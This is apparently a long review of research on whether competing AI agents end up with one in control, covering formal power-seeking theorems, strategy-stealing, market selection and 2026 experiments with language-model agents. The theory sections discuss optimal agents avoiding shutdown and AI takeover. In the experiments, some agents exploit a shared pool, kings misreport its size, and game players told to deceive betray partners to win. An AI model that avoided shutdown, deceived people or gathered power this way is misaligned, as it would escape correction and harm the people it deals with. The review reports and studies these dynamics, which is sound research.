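Suppose AI systems became capable enough to compete for control of the future. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, call the question of whether one or several would end up in control the *polarity problem*. In a draft paper, they consider AI agents that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. Their basic model has two agents and three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how long the follower needs to prepare a defence, and how far the follower lags behind. The leader ends up alone if

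$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}.$$

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the follower is 15 days behind and a defence takes 3 days, the follower is ready on day 18 and both survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the follower is 60 days behind, the leader wins before the follower starts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't claim to know the real values. They tentatively expect attacks to be quicker to prepare than defences at low levels of investment, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw the defender missed. With enough investment, the defender may find most of the flaws, which would favour defence.

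The leader in this model is also more likely to attack. A follower that prepares an attack instead of a defence may be defenceless if the leader strikes first. In Bilancini and colleagues' terms, the stronger side attacks more readily, so both models point towards a single winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that agents have more reason to defend themselves when there are more of them and none is sure of being ahead. Larger penalties for a failed attack also make attacks less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave out bargaining because of the commitment problem, in which a leader could accept concessions and attack anyway.

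A successful attack in the polarity model disables its victim permanently, which is the opposite of what Bilancini and colleagues assume about groups with nothing. If AI agents can be permanently disabled in this way, the long-run averages in this section have little relevance to them, because the first decisive conflict would determine the outcome. The averages would become relevant if disabled agents could return, for instance because someone had kept a copy and had the hardware to run it. Even then, they would be informative only after very many conflicts. Levine and Modica describe applying their model to current affairs as particularly speculative, partly because modern institutions are so recent.

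The role of outsiders may not carry over easily to AI agents either. England and the nomads of Central Asia could interfere with their neighbours from behind water, desert or mountains. AI agents that share networks and data centres may have no comparable protection. People who control those facilities could act as outsiders, but only if the agents couldn't disempower them first.

Fanatic bands lose their empires because their members come to prefer comfort to conquest. An AI agent that valued power for its own sake would have no such preference. In Levine and Modica's model, a society of such agents could keep its power at the maximum indefinitely, and if outsiders were too weak to prevent hegemony, it would have a long-run advantage over every weaker society.

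## Whether agents with other goals can keep up with those that seek power

Few agents want only power. A firm wants market share for the profit it brings, and a state may want an army because it fears its neighbours. If such agents can gather power as fast as a power-maximiser, they can use it for their own purposes later, and the power-maximiser has no special advantage. If they can't, long competition will tend to leave power with agents that want it for its own sake.

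### Power as a means

Resources and freedom of action help with almost any goal, so agents that want very different things may all have reason to seek them. Philosophers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a formal version for a single agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their measure of the power an agent has in state *s*:

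$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\;E\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

The reward function *R* gives the agent's reward for each state, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for its current state, *s*. *V*\* is the most discounted reward it can get from *s* onwards, with discount factor δ. *E* is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as δ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could expect to do if it didn't yet know what it would want.

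Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of about 0.67, and one that can choose among nine has a power of 0.9. Turner's formula doesn't include rivals, so an agent alone on an island can have a lot of power by Turner's definition but none by Dahl's or Weber's.

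Turner and colleagues proved two theorems about this measure. The first generalises the point about options by showing that at least as many reassignments of the rewards give more power to the state with more options as to the one with fewer. The second is a similar result about which action is optimal, provided the agent can't reach the same states another way. For example, one door might lead to shutdown and another to a room with two places to stay, with the rewards 1, 2 and 3 assigned to these three end states in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so a patient agent would choose the room in the other four. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that very patient ones would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

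Thorstad argues that the theorems are much weaker than the claim people use them to support, that many intelligent agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about things that robbery would harm. An agent that wants to be in the best position to save the whales is also seeking power in Turner's sense, without threatening anyone.

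He also objects to predicting what agents will do by counting their options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the two-place room, so the theorems imply that agents will tend to go there. If real agents would do so, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

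Thorstad's last objection is that agents don't get their values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Training also pushes an AI system towards some values and away from others.

This seems right as a criticism of the theorems, though it leaves open how well training works. Thorstad thinks very large errors are unlikely in systems that understand human morality. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, when he asked, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means. Competition also gives agents reasons to seek power that a single-agent model leaves out, as it did for McBride and Skaperdas's rivals.

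### When one player's power is another's loss

Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends Turner's measure to several players. A player's power is the most it could earn under each goal it might have, averaged over those goals, if all the others kept to their current strategies.

In one game, two players, A and B, each show one side of a coin. A gets a point if the sides match, and B gets it if they differ.

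| A's strategy | B's strategy | A's power | B's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always heads | Random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

There is only one point to win, but in the last row each player could be sure of winning it if the other kept showing heads, so both have full power. Stavrianos proved that in any constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, total power is at least that number. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making its best reply.

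One player's gain in power therefore exactly matches the other players' loss only when no one makes mistakes. As players get better at the game, they make fewer mistakes that others can exploit, so power becomes scarcer. When a commenter called this obvious, Turner, who mentored the project, replied that he had at first expected total power to be constant however people played.

The proof covers a single round between players with directly opposed interests. Stavrianos suspects that if all players want exactly the same outcome, each can have as much power as it would in its best case. So an agent that gathers power threatens others more when its goals conflict more with theirs.

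### Copying a rival's strategy

The *strategy-stealing assumption* is the claim that agents with good values suffer no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy their rivals' strategies for gaining influence. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, stated it for humans and "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Under this assumption, a group of humans of similar size could use a strategy analogous to any the AI could use to influence the long-run future, and would end up with about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it.

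The name comes from an old proof about board games. If an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

Christiano cites an argument by Jessica Taylor that if an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest, humans should expect to keep 99% on average. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry the AI and each group should expect the same share. One of these hundred agents could still end up with everything, as in the yard-sale model, but the chance that it would be the AI is only 1%.

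A comment on the post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, points out that Taylor's argument requires zero-sum games. In other games, an agent may gain by threatening to destroy things that its rivals value. The comment also says that some goals may be easier to pursue than others, because it is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals whose achievement people can check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. For example, a company can count clicks much more easily than it can tell whether its customers are better off.

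In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that they may waste the influence they gain. Christiano replied that he had stated the assumption for the sake of argument. He also worried that people would hand their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Waste that agreements can stop, and an edge they can't

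In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that discussions of competition often treat as one. The first is competition that leaves everybody worse off than they need to be. For example, two states might build huge arsenals although both would prefer small ones, or several groups might race to settle space and burn most of what they find to get there first. Every participant would like to stop, so the solution is coordination. That may be very hard, as the commitment problem shows, but nobody opposes it in principle.

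The other problem arises when some agents have an advantage because of what they value. Carlsmith's main example is the power-maximiser, which he called "locust-like". Suppose that using up a whole galaxy's resources would get an agent to the next galaxy 1% faster. An AI that wanted to make as many paper clips as possible would rather save the resources for paper clips, so it would readily agree to a ban on using them up this way. A power-maximiser only wants to keep growing and consuming, so it has no reason to agree.

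How much the extra 1% matters depends on whether latecomers can still get anything. If each agent expands into its own region of space, going 1% faster gives it about 3% more volume in the same time. If two agents start from the same place and the first to arrive can hold what it finds, the faster one gets everything. A power-maximiser might still accept some agreements, for instance to avoid a war that would leave it with less power, but it won't give up growth for the sake of anything else.

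Moral constraints may also be a handicap, because an agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from than one willing to do either. The disadvantage may be small where others remember and punish such behaviour. The problem is harder when the most competitive strategy itself involves suffering or tyranny, since an agent that copied it would be creating what it wanted to prevent. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith considers that too little evidence to rule out more competitive systems that are much less pleasant.

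Some agents also have others to protect. An AI that looks after human beings has to use some of its resources to keep them fed and safe, while its rival does not. The size of this disadvantage depends on how the resources needed for protection grow. Suppose both agents start with 100 units of resources that grow by 10% a round, and protection uses 1 unit in the first round.

| Cost of protection | Protector's resources compared with its rival's after 100 rounds |
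|---|---|
| 1 unit every round | 90% |
| 1% of its resources every round | 40% |

A fixed expense takes a smaller share of an agent's resources as the agent gets richer, so it amounts to losing a tenth of the starting resources once. If the expense grows with the agent, the losses compound. The direct expense of protecting a fixed number of people is therefore fairly harmless, and the greater danger may be that a rival can threaten them.

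An agent may also save effort by not caring what its successors want. One that does care has to check every new copy or redesign of itself, and may decide not to make copies it can't control. Similarly, agents that act without much reflection may get ahead of more careful ones, even if they would regret their choices if they thought them over.

An agent can also lose through persuasion, without losing any resources. If some values are easier to spread than others, an agent may adopt another agent's goals and start using its own resources to pursue them.

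Carlsmith accepts that this test of the assumption is somewhat unfair because he could choose the rival, and for almost any agent, one can imagine another with some advantage over it. Real rivals may have moral constraints or dependants of their own. An inherent advantage becomes a practical problem only if an agent that has it comes into existence and grows large enough to matter. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing at least power-maximisers from doing so, although enforcing such a ban also has serious dangers.

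### Who survives in a market

Economists have studied a peaceful version of this question, in which many agents trade over a very long time. The old *market selection hypothesis* holds that markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) examines which agents survive in allocations that are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In any such allocation, whether an agent survives or its consumption shrinks to nothing depends only on its discount factor and beliefs, not on what it likes to consume.

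A simple case shows why. Suppose each agent's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it consumes. It will then save a fraction δ of its wealth in every period and consume the rest. An agent with δ = 0.99 saves 99% and one with δ = 0.98 saves 98%. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of their wealth grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98 each period, and

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^{100} \approx 2.8.$$

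If they start equal, the more patient agent has about 73% of their combined wealth after 100 periods and 99% after 453.

Beliefs work in a similar way. Suppose the agents bet on a fair coin each period, dividing their savings between heads and tails according to how likely they think each is. One agent wrongly believes heads comes up 60% of the time. The table assumes 50 heads and 50 tails over 100 periods.

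| Agent that pulls ahead | Agent that falls behind | Ratio of wealth after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, δ = 0.99 | Correct beliefs, δ = 0.98 | 2.8 |
| Correct beliefs | Mistaken beliefs, same δ | 7.7 |
| Correct beliefs, δ = 0.98 | Mistaken beliefs, δ = 0.99 | 2.8 |
| Correct beliefs, consumes nothing | Correct beliefs, δ = 0.99 | 2.7 |

Misjudging a coin's probability of heads by ten percentage points hurts an agent more here than its greater patience helps, so it can lose to a less patient agent with accurate beliefs.

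The agent in the last row is the closest thing to a power-maximiser in a market. It gets ahead because it never spends anything on itself, and any other agent could do the same for as long as it was willing to wait. An agent that wants to fill the world with paintings, for example, can save everything now and paint later. This supports the strategy-stealing assumption, but if the competition never ends, the agent can keep up with the power-maximiser only by never painting.

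Christiano thought that an AI that cares more about the long term than people do might have only a one-time advantage. That is true if people spend part of their wealth on the present and then save the rest as patiently as the AI does. If both started with equal wealth and people spent half of theirs at once, people would stay at half the AI's wealth. But if people are a little less patient in every period, the gap keeps widening. With equal starting wealth and discount factors of 0.98 for people and 0.99 for the AI, people would fall below half the AI's wealth after 69 periods.

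The market result extends to economies with complete markets, where agents can trade claims on every possible future event. Blume and Easley show that it can fail when some of these markets are missing, and that an agent's tastes can then affect its survival. The economist Tarek Coury likewise found that incomplete markets allow a range of beliefs to persist, including some that never approach the truth, whatever the traders' discount factors. In a later paper, Blume and Easley show that even with complete markets, the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

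### What force changes

In these market models, agents lose wealth only by consuming it or making bad bets, because nobody can take it from them. If raiders seized 2% of the patient agent's savings each period, it would keep only 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of its wealth and would fall behind the less patient agent that saves 98% and suffers no raids. The patient agent could pay for guards, but that would also use up wealth, and if it defended itself badly, its large savings would make it an attractive target.

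Agents' preferences also matter again once they can use force. A pacifist and a conqueror who are equally patient and well informed have the same prospects in a market, but in a war their prospects also depend on whether they are willing to attack first, how much they fear being wiped out, and whether a rival can threaten something they love. Carlsmith worried about some of these differences.

The effect of patience can also reverse. Patience makes a trader richer, but in McBride and Skaperdas's model, it leads rivals to fight, even though both would be better off disarmed. That outcome isn't Pareto optimal, so the market result doesn't apply to it.

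Complete markets also depend on somebody enforcing contracts, and without enforcement rivals face the commitment problem again. A state normally secures property and enforces contracts, but often nobody does this between states. Market selection is therefore useful for understanding rivals under a common law, but of little use for understanding rivals that can conquer each other.

### Whether competition goes on shaping values

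If agents could always copy the winning strategy, values and competition would be *decoupled*, meaning that competition would no longer favour some values over others. All agents would behave alike while the contest lasted, and the winners would then act on their own values.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives several reasons why advanced AI could keep the same goals for a long time. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems needn't age, could store their goals with error correction, and could return to an earlier version if they noticed that their goals had drifted.

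The case against decoupling is that preserving goals takes time and resources. An agent that insists on successors that share its goals may have to test each new design before using it, while a less careful rival moves on to the next one. But carelessness helps only up to a point, because an agent whose successors want completely different things has spread its power without spreading its values. Competition might therefore favour a moderate amount of care, in which case goals would keep changing a little from one generation to the next and competition would go on selecting among them. Nobody knows how much time and effort AI systems will need to verify their successors. Assadi notes that systems built like today's may find their own workings about as hard to read and change as people find their brains.

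Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

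He names three conditions that could each prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are competitive but unwanted. Rivals could enforce limits among themselves, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did by limiting licences and taking turns at fishing spots. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, possibly including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

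If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no coordination}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage}),$$

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Assadi concludes that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. With a 50% chance of failure at each step, the lower bound is 12.5%. With a 20% chance, it is 0.8%, so moderate confidence in each condition can add up to great confidence overall. But this works only if the later conditions remain likely after the earlier ones have failed. A world whose states couldn't agree to form a government may also be one whose states can't coordinate in other ways.

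Competition doesn't seem to constrain the world that strongly today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, which Assadi thinks probably harms their economies. He suggests that technology has been changing too fast for competition to eliminate such practices. If progress slowed, competition would have time to eliminate them.

Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, is fairly hopeful, because competition created human values. Cooperating groups can defeat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured friendship and kindness, and also anger at cheats, which helps sustain cooperation. Beren also doubts that competition makes everything the same. Many kinds of plankton coexist even though they compete fiercely in much the same water. When one species becomes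 very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Beren compares this to a coalition forming against somebody who is taking over.

For this kind of cooperation, agents must have roughly equal power, gain from interacting with each other, remember past behaviour, communicate well, and have some way to deal with cheats. Beren adds that they mustn't be too good at calculation. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would pay. An AI that could work out every such case might cooperate nearly all the time without valuing cooperation.

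AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could have longer memories, and they might be able to inspect each other's thoughts, which would make cheating difficult. But two AIs that each cared about only one thing, one about paper clips and the other about staplers, would have less to trade than people who care about many things. Beren also thinks AI could remove one of the main limits on the size of empires. A pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want to be pharaoh, whereas an AI could send out copies of itself. Agents might also merge into larger ones, and Beren accepts that this could end with a single agent in control.

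A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* doubts that competition among advanced AI systems would most favour friendship, play or democracy, and mentions merging and copying as alternatives.

Beren's argument is weakest in assuming that agents have roughly equal power, because a compounding lead ends that equality. Beren notes that being stronger than any one rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together. A leader that is only stronger than each rival can still be opposed by a coalition, but one that is stronger than all of them combined no longer needs their cooperation. Humans' treatment of farm animals is an example, since people's capacity for great kindness towards each other has done little for the animals they farm.

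## What language-model agents do with unequal power

Beren's hopes for competition depend on agents having roughly equal power. In 2026, several research groups tested how agents built on language models such as GPT-5 act when power is unequal. In each round of a game, a program describes the situation to the model in words, and the model replies with a move and its reasons.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents chose quantities in a repeated market game. Each extra unit that one agent chooses makes every unit less profitable for both. Two equal agents that choose 5 units each earn 25 per round. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns about 28, although either could then earn about 32 by choosing more. The equal agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When one agent valued each unit much more than the other did,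 neither held back, and each chose roughly the quantity that earned it the most given the other's choice.

Yao and colleagues describe this change as sudden but give no figure for the gap that triggers it. They also coached their agents, telling them in the prompt for a second game that everyone would gain from lower bids and advising them to punish anyone who took advantage. So the experiment is better evidence that inequality can end cooperation than that equal agents would cooperate without coaching.

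### A boss, a king and a shared pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than the others over a shared resource. The simulation, SovSim, has four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round, an agent can take up to $30 in steps of $3. If at least $12 remains, the remainder doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Otherwise, the pool collapses for good. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remains after everyone has taken their share.

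An agent that takes a dollar earns 33 cents but loses 25 cents of the shared part, a net gain of about 8 cents. Each of the other three agents also loses 25 cents. In a single round, a selfish agent would therefore take all it could. Over many rounds, a full pool recovers only if the four take no more than $60 in total, or $15 each.

There are four versions of the game:

- **Equals:** all four agents choose at the same time.
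- **Boss:** three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and moves last, with the same $30 limit.
- **King:** three peasants choose first. The king moves last and can take everything that remains.
- **King who can lie:** the king also tells the peasants how large the pool is, and they can't check.

Borah copied the first three versions from an experiment with people that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker reported in 2011. They put 280 people into 70 groups of four, and each group played a single round. Kings with the same power took an average of $18.16 when the pool belonged to the group from the start, but only $0.63 when the players started with private money and chose how much to contribute to a fund.

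The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Each figure comes from five runs.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
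| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For the first six models, survival rates fell by an average of 53% under a boss, 77% under a king and 87% under a king who could lie. Across all eleven models, the average falls were 35%, 73% and 87%. The drop in survival under a boss therefore depends much more on which models are in the sample than the drop under a king does.

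### Taking more without ruining the pool

GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round and its workers took about $9 each, for a total of $57, just under the $60 that the pool can replace. If everyone also took $30 in the last round, these amounts would give the group $942, which matches the average that Borah reports. The boss would earn about $293 and each worker about $216, whereas four equal GPT-5 agents earned about $231 each.

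The workers offset the boss's larger share by taking less, which allowed the pool to survive. This resembles the lopsided pattern in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If survival of the pool were the only measure, this outcome would count as successful cooperation.

Without the $30 limit, GPT-5's pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds. The peasants' behaviour changed along with the king's. GPT-5's workers took more than an equal sustainable share in 8% of their choices under a boss, but its peasants did so in 64% of theirs under a king. In their written reasoning, the peasants often treated cooperation as futile when the king could take everything anyway. This is a commitment problem like the one between armed rivals. Even a king that intends to hold back cannot commit to doing so, so the peasants have less reason to leave anything in the pool.

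The stronger agent doesn't always exploit the weaker ones. When Gemini 3.1 Flash played both roles, the peasants took more than an equal sustainable share in every round, while the king did so in only one of 12. The shared pool survived because the king took little enough to offset the peasants' overuse.

### Kings that made themselves poorer

Even a king that cares only about its own payoff has good reason to limit what it takes. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. If the king takes all $84, it earns $28 and the game ends. If it takes $24, the remaining $60 doubles to $120, and the king earns $23 in this round and can earn the same in every later one, for a total of $276 over 12 rounds.

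GPT-4o's king followed a similar plan in at least one run. It took about $15 per round until the last round, then about $75, on the grounds that there was no future left to protect. A patient, selfish agent would have behaved in much the same way, so GPT-4o's perfect survival record under a king is weak evidence of goodwill.

GPT-4o mini's king, by contrast, took nearly everything in the first round of every run. The model could identify this as a mistake. In separate tests, Borah asked six models, including this one, whether taking the maximum at once or taking a sustainable amount would earn more over several rounds. All of them answered correctly at least 92% of the time.

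These collapses are poor evidence that language models seek power. An agent trying to maximise its power would have preserved the pool, because it can't gain more power from an empty one. The collapses look more like failures to plan ahead, which can be disastrous for the other agents when the model at fault has more power.

Borah also found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) across the eleven models between how much of the remaining pool the dominant agent (the king) took and how long the pool lasted. Part of this correlation is built in, because a king that takes the whole pool ends the game. The peasants' choices also affect how long the pool lasts. All of o4-mini's peasants took more than a sustainable share in every round under a king, so its pools would have shrunk quickly even if the king had taken much less.

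### Kings that could lie

In the runs of six models, kings that could misreport the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models usually understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less. The instructions nearly invited misreporting, since they said the king's announcement didn't need to match the true value.

Lying changed who got the money more than how long the pool lasted. Average survival fell from 4.5 rounds to 3.8, which could easily be due to chance. The king's average share of what the peasants left rose from about 56% to 65%, and payoffs became less equal. The peasants had no way to punish a liar, and catching the lie helped little. In a separate test, o4-mini recognised every false announcement, but its pools still collapsed after about one round.

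### How far the pool results go

Borah ran each model only five times per version, which is very few. The models were also set to choose the most likely wording each time, so some models' runs were almost identical and count for less than five independent tests. The main result held when Borah made two of the models' answers more random. GPT-4o's pool under a king then survived in 80% to 100% of runs, while GPT-4o mini's never survived. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names also made little difference for these two models, so they probably weren't imitating stories about greedy kings.

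The comparison with people is less convincing. GPT-4o's kings took an average of $17.40 in the first round, close to the $18.16 that human kings took. But in the same table, human peasants left only $13.41 for the king, which is less than he is listed as taking, so at least one of the human figures must measure something other than what its label indicates. The people also played only one round, so a human king could empty the pool without losing anything in later rounds.

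The results don't show a trend from older to newer models either. GPT-4o, the steadiest model in the table, dates from 2024, and the newer GPT-5 did much worse under a king. Systems released since could do better or worse than both.

SovSim's most important limit for studying dominance is that the king's power never changes. The king can't use what it takes in one round to become stronger in the next, and the peasants can't talk to each other, punish the king or replace it. SovSim tests what agents do with power they are given, and provides little evidence about whether they would gather it themselves.

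### Conquest with partners

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents gather power. Four players fight over 12 territories in a simplified version of the board game Risk. A player gets two new troops per turn and two more for each region it fully controls, so holding one region doubles its supply, a simple form of compounding advantage. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to achieve its goal wins.

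On its turn, a player can open one private conversation with a rival. The two may agree on anything, such as a truce or a joint attack, but the rules don't enforce the agreement. A player can also send up to two troops per turn to a rival's territory, so it can follow through on a promise of help.

To find out what helps an agent win, the researchers changed one agent's instructions or options and kept its three opponents the same. They ran 162 games for each change, using six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. The last column gives the probability of a difference from the baseline at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.

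| Change to one agent | Win rate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 22.2% | |
| Can't negotiate | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to keep one partner throughout | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to propose deals in its own favour | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to seek troops from rivals | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

An agent without partners won only about half as often as it did with them. It lost possible allies, while its rivals could still negotiate with each other. Even in a game with a single winner, an agent trying to conquer needs others to help it, or at least to leave it alone for a while.

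The agent also needs to be able to change partners. Agents that had to keep one partner used deception in 7% of their negotiations instead of 21%, and kept 77% of their agreements instead of 71%. They seemed to win less often, although the difference could be due to chance.

In one game, a player called Yellow allied with both Blue and Green while hiding from Blue that their goals conflicted. Yellow then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its support for several more turns, and finally attacked Blue to win. Yellow faced no retaliation for this last betrayal because the game ended there. Without a known last round, former partners might have remembered it.

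Agents told to deceive did so in 83% of their negotiations, according to another language model that read their private reasoning, but they kept 62% of their agreements. Their instructions were to convince rivals that actions in the agent's own interest were also in the rivals' interest, so much of the deception was probably misleading argument rather than broken promises.

These gains came against opponents that hadn't been told to deceive. If all four players followed the same advice, they couldn't each win a third of the games, because their win rates can't add up to more than 100%. Like extortion in a large population, deception may stop helping players once it spreads, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't test this.

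The statistical evidence is also modest. With five comparisons, a strict correction for multiple testing would require a *p* below 0.01, and none of the changes meets that standard. The overall pattern makes sense, but any single row of the table could be partly due to chance.

The researchers also had 40 people play a total of 82 games against AI opponents. People won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, the average AI agent won 22% and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, though Gemini treated its partners very differently from the way people did.

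| Player | Promises to send troops, per deal | Promises of troops received, per deal | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.06 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 | 0.27 | 78% |
| Average AI agent | 0.38 | 0.28 | 70% |

People took help and rarely offered it. Gemini 3.1 Pro promised more help than it received and kept its promises more often than people did, although it deceived its partners in 31% of negotiations. So a player could do well in this game without being an unreliable partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been better at the rest of the game, such as choosing where to attack.

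The agents were told that only one player could win, so they had little choice but to put power first. The researchers note that a harmless-looking game drew out deception that models would refuse if asked for it directly. The game may therefore overstate or understate how much agents seek power or deceive in ordinary work. The researchers didn't report whether players that took a region early won more often, which would have measured how far a lead compounds.

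### Authority that nobody assigned

In both of these games, the researchers decided which kinds of power existed and how agents could use them. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave no agent any authority and looked for signs of it later. They simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds to test a sociological theory about rural China. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. In each round, agents made speeches and proposed who should do which work, but each then decided for itself. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how far others followed its proposals.

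Some agents had more authority than others, and the differences didn't fade over the 30 rounds. Agents that made more proposals had much more authority, but those that earned higher payoffs or talked more did not reliably have more.

The measure may explain part of this result, since others can't follow an agent that proposes nothing to them. Rich agents also had nothing to invest or give away, because agents pooled what they produced, divided it according to their preferences and consumed it. The village had no equivalent of the vote-buying in the Singapore election experiment, so the result leaves open whether wealth would turn into authority where agents could spend it.

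The strength of the hierarchy also depended on how the researchers built the agents. They had added modules that made each agent judge others' emotions and morals and keep track of its relationships. Without these modules, average authority fell by 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini and by 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The published table gives identical figures for the first two models on this and several other measures, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so one set may be a mistake.

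Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report that agents with equal power also form "tribes" that take control of a shared resource. In each round, three or four agents separately decide whether to request one unit from a supply that can serve only one or two of them. With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31%.

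The agents never communicated and didn't know who else was playing. The tribes are three clusters that the researchers found when they sorted 154 agents by behaviour, and the clusters partly reflect personalities assigned in the prompts. For example, 58% of agents told to be cautious ended up in the "conservative" cluster.

Those conservative agents went without the resource for up to 73.5 rounds in a row on average, but they may have been winning the game as the researchers defined it, rather than being dominated by the others. The scoring rule also rewarded staying away from an overloaded supply. If the supply overloads in 72.5% of rounds, an agent that always stays away averages +0.45 per round, while one that always makes a request averages −0.45. No agent could use one round's success to improve its chances in the next, so the study provides evidence about poor coordination but little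 about power.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game closer to the question. Players start with the same mix of productive capacity and military power, and each can attack one rival per turn. If they use up their shared biosphere, everyone loses. Otherwise, they can win together by surviving until the last turn, or one can win alone by eliminating all the others. Agents in this game can choose whether to put power first. Borah's kings didn't have that choice because they already had power, and the players in the conquest game had to put power first to win.

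## Whether leads compound among AI developers and states

Companies that build language models compete with one another repeatedly, and they are now the most common subject of the claim that leads compound. The claim rests on three feedback loops. A better model can speed up research on the next one, earn more revenue to spend on computing power, and attract more use, which supplies training data.

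Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model all three loops in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think the revenue loop already operates inside individual firms, but revenue only loosely limits what AI companies can spend, because investors fund most of it. A company that falls behind can keep buying chips as long as investors expect it to recover. The data loop is mostly theory so far, since hardly anyone outside the companies knows what they spend on data.

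### How long leads have lasted

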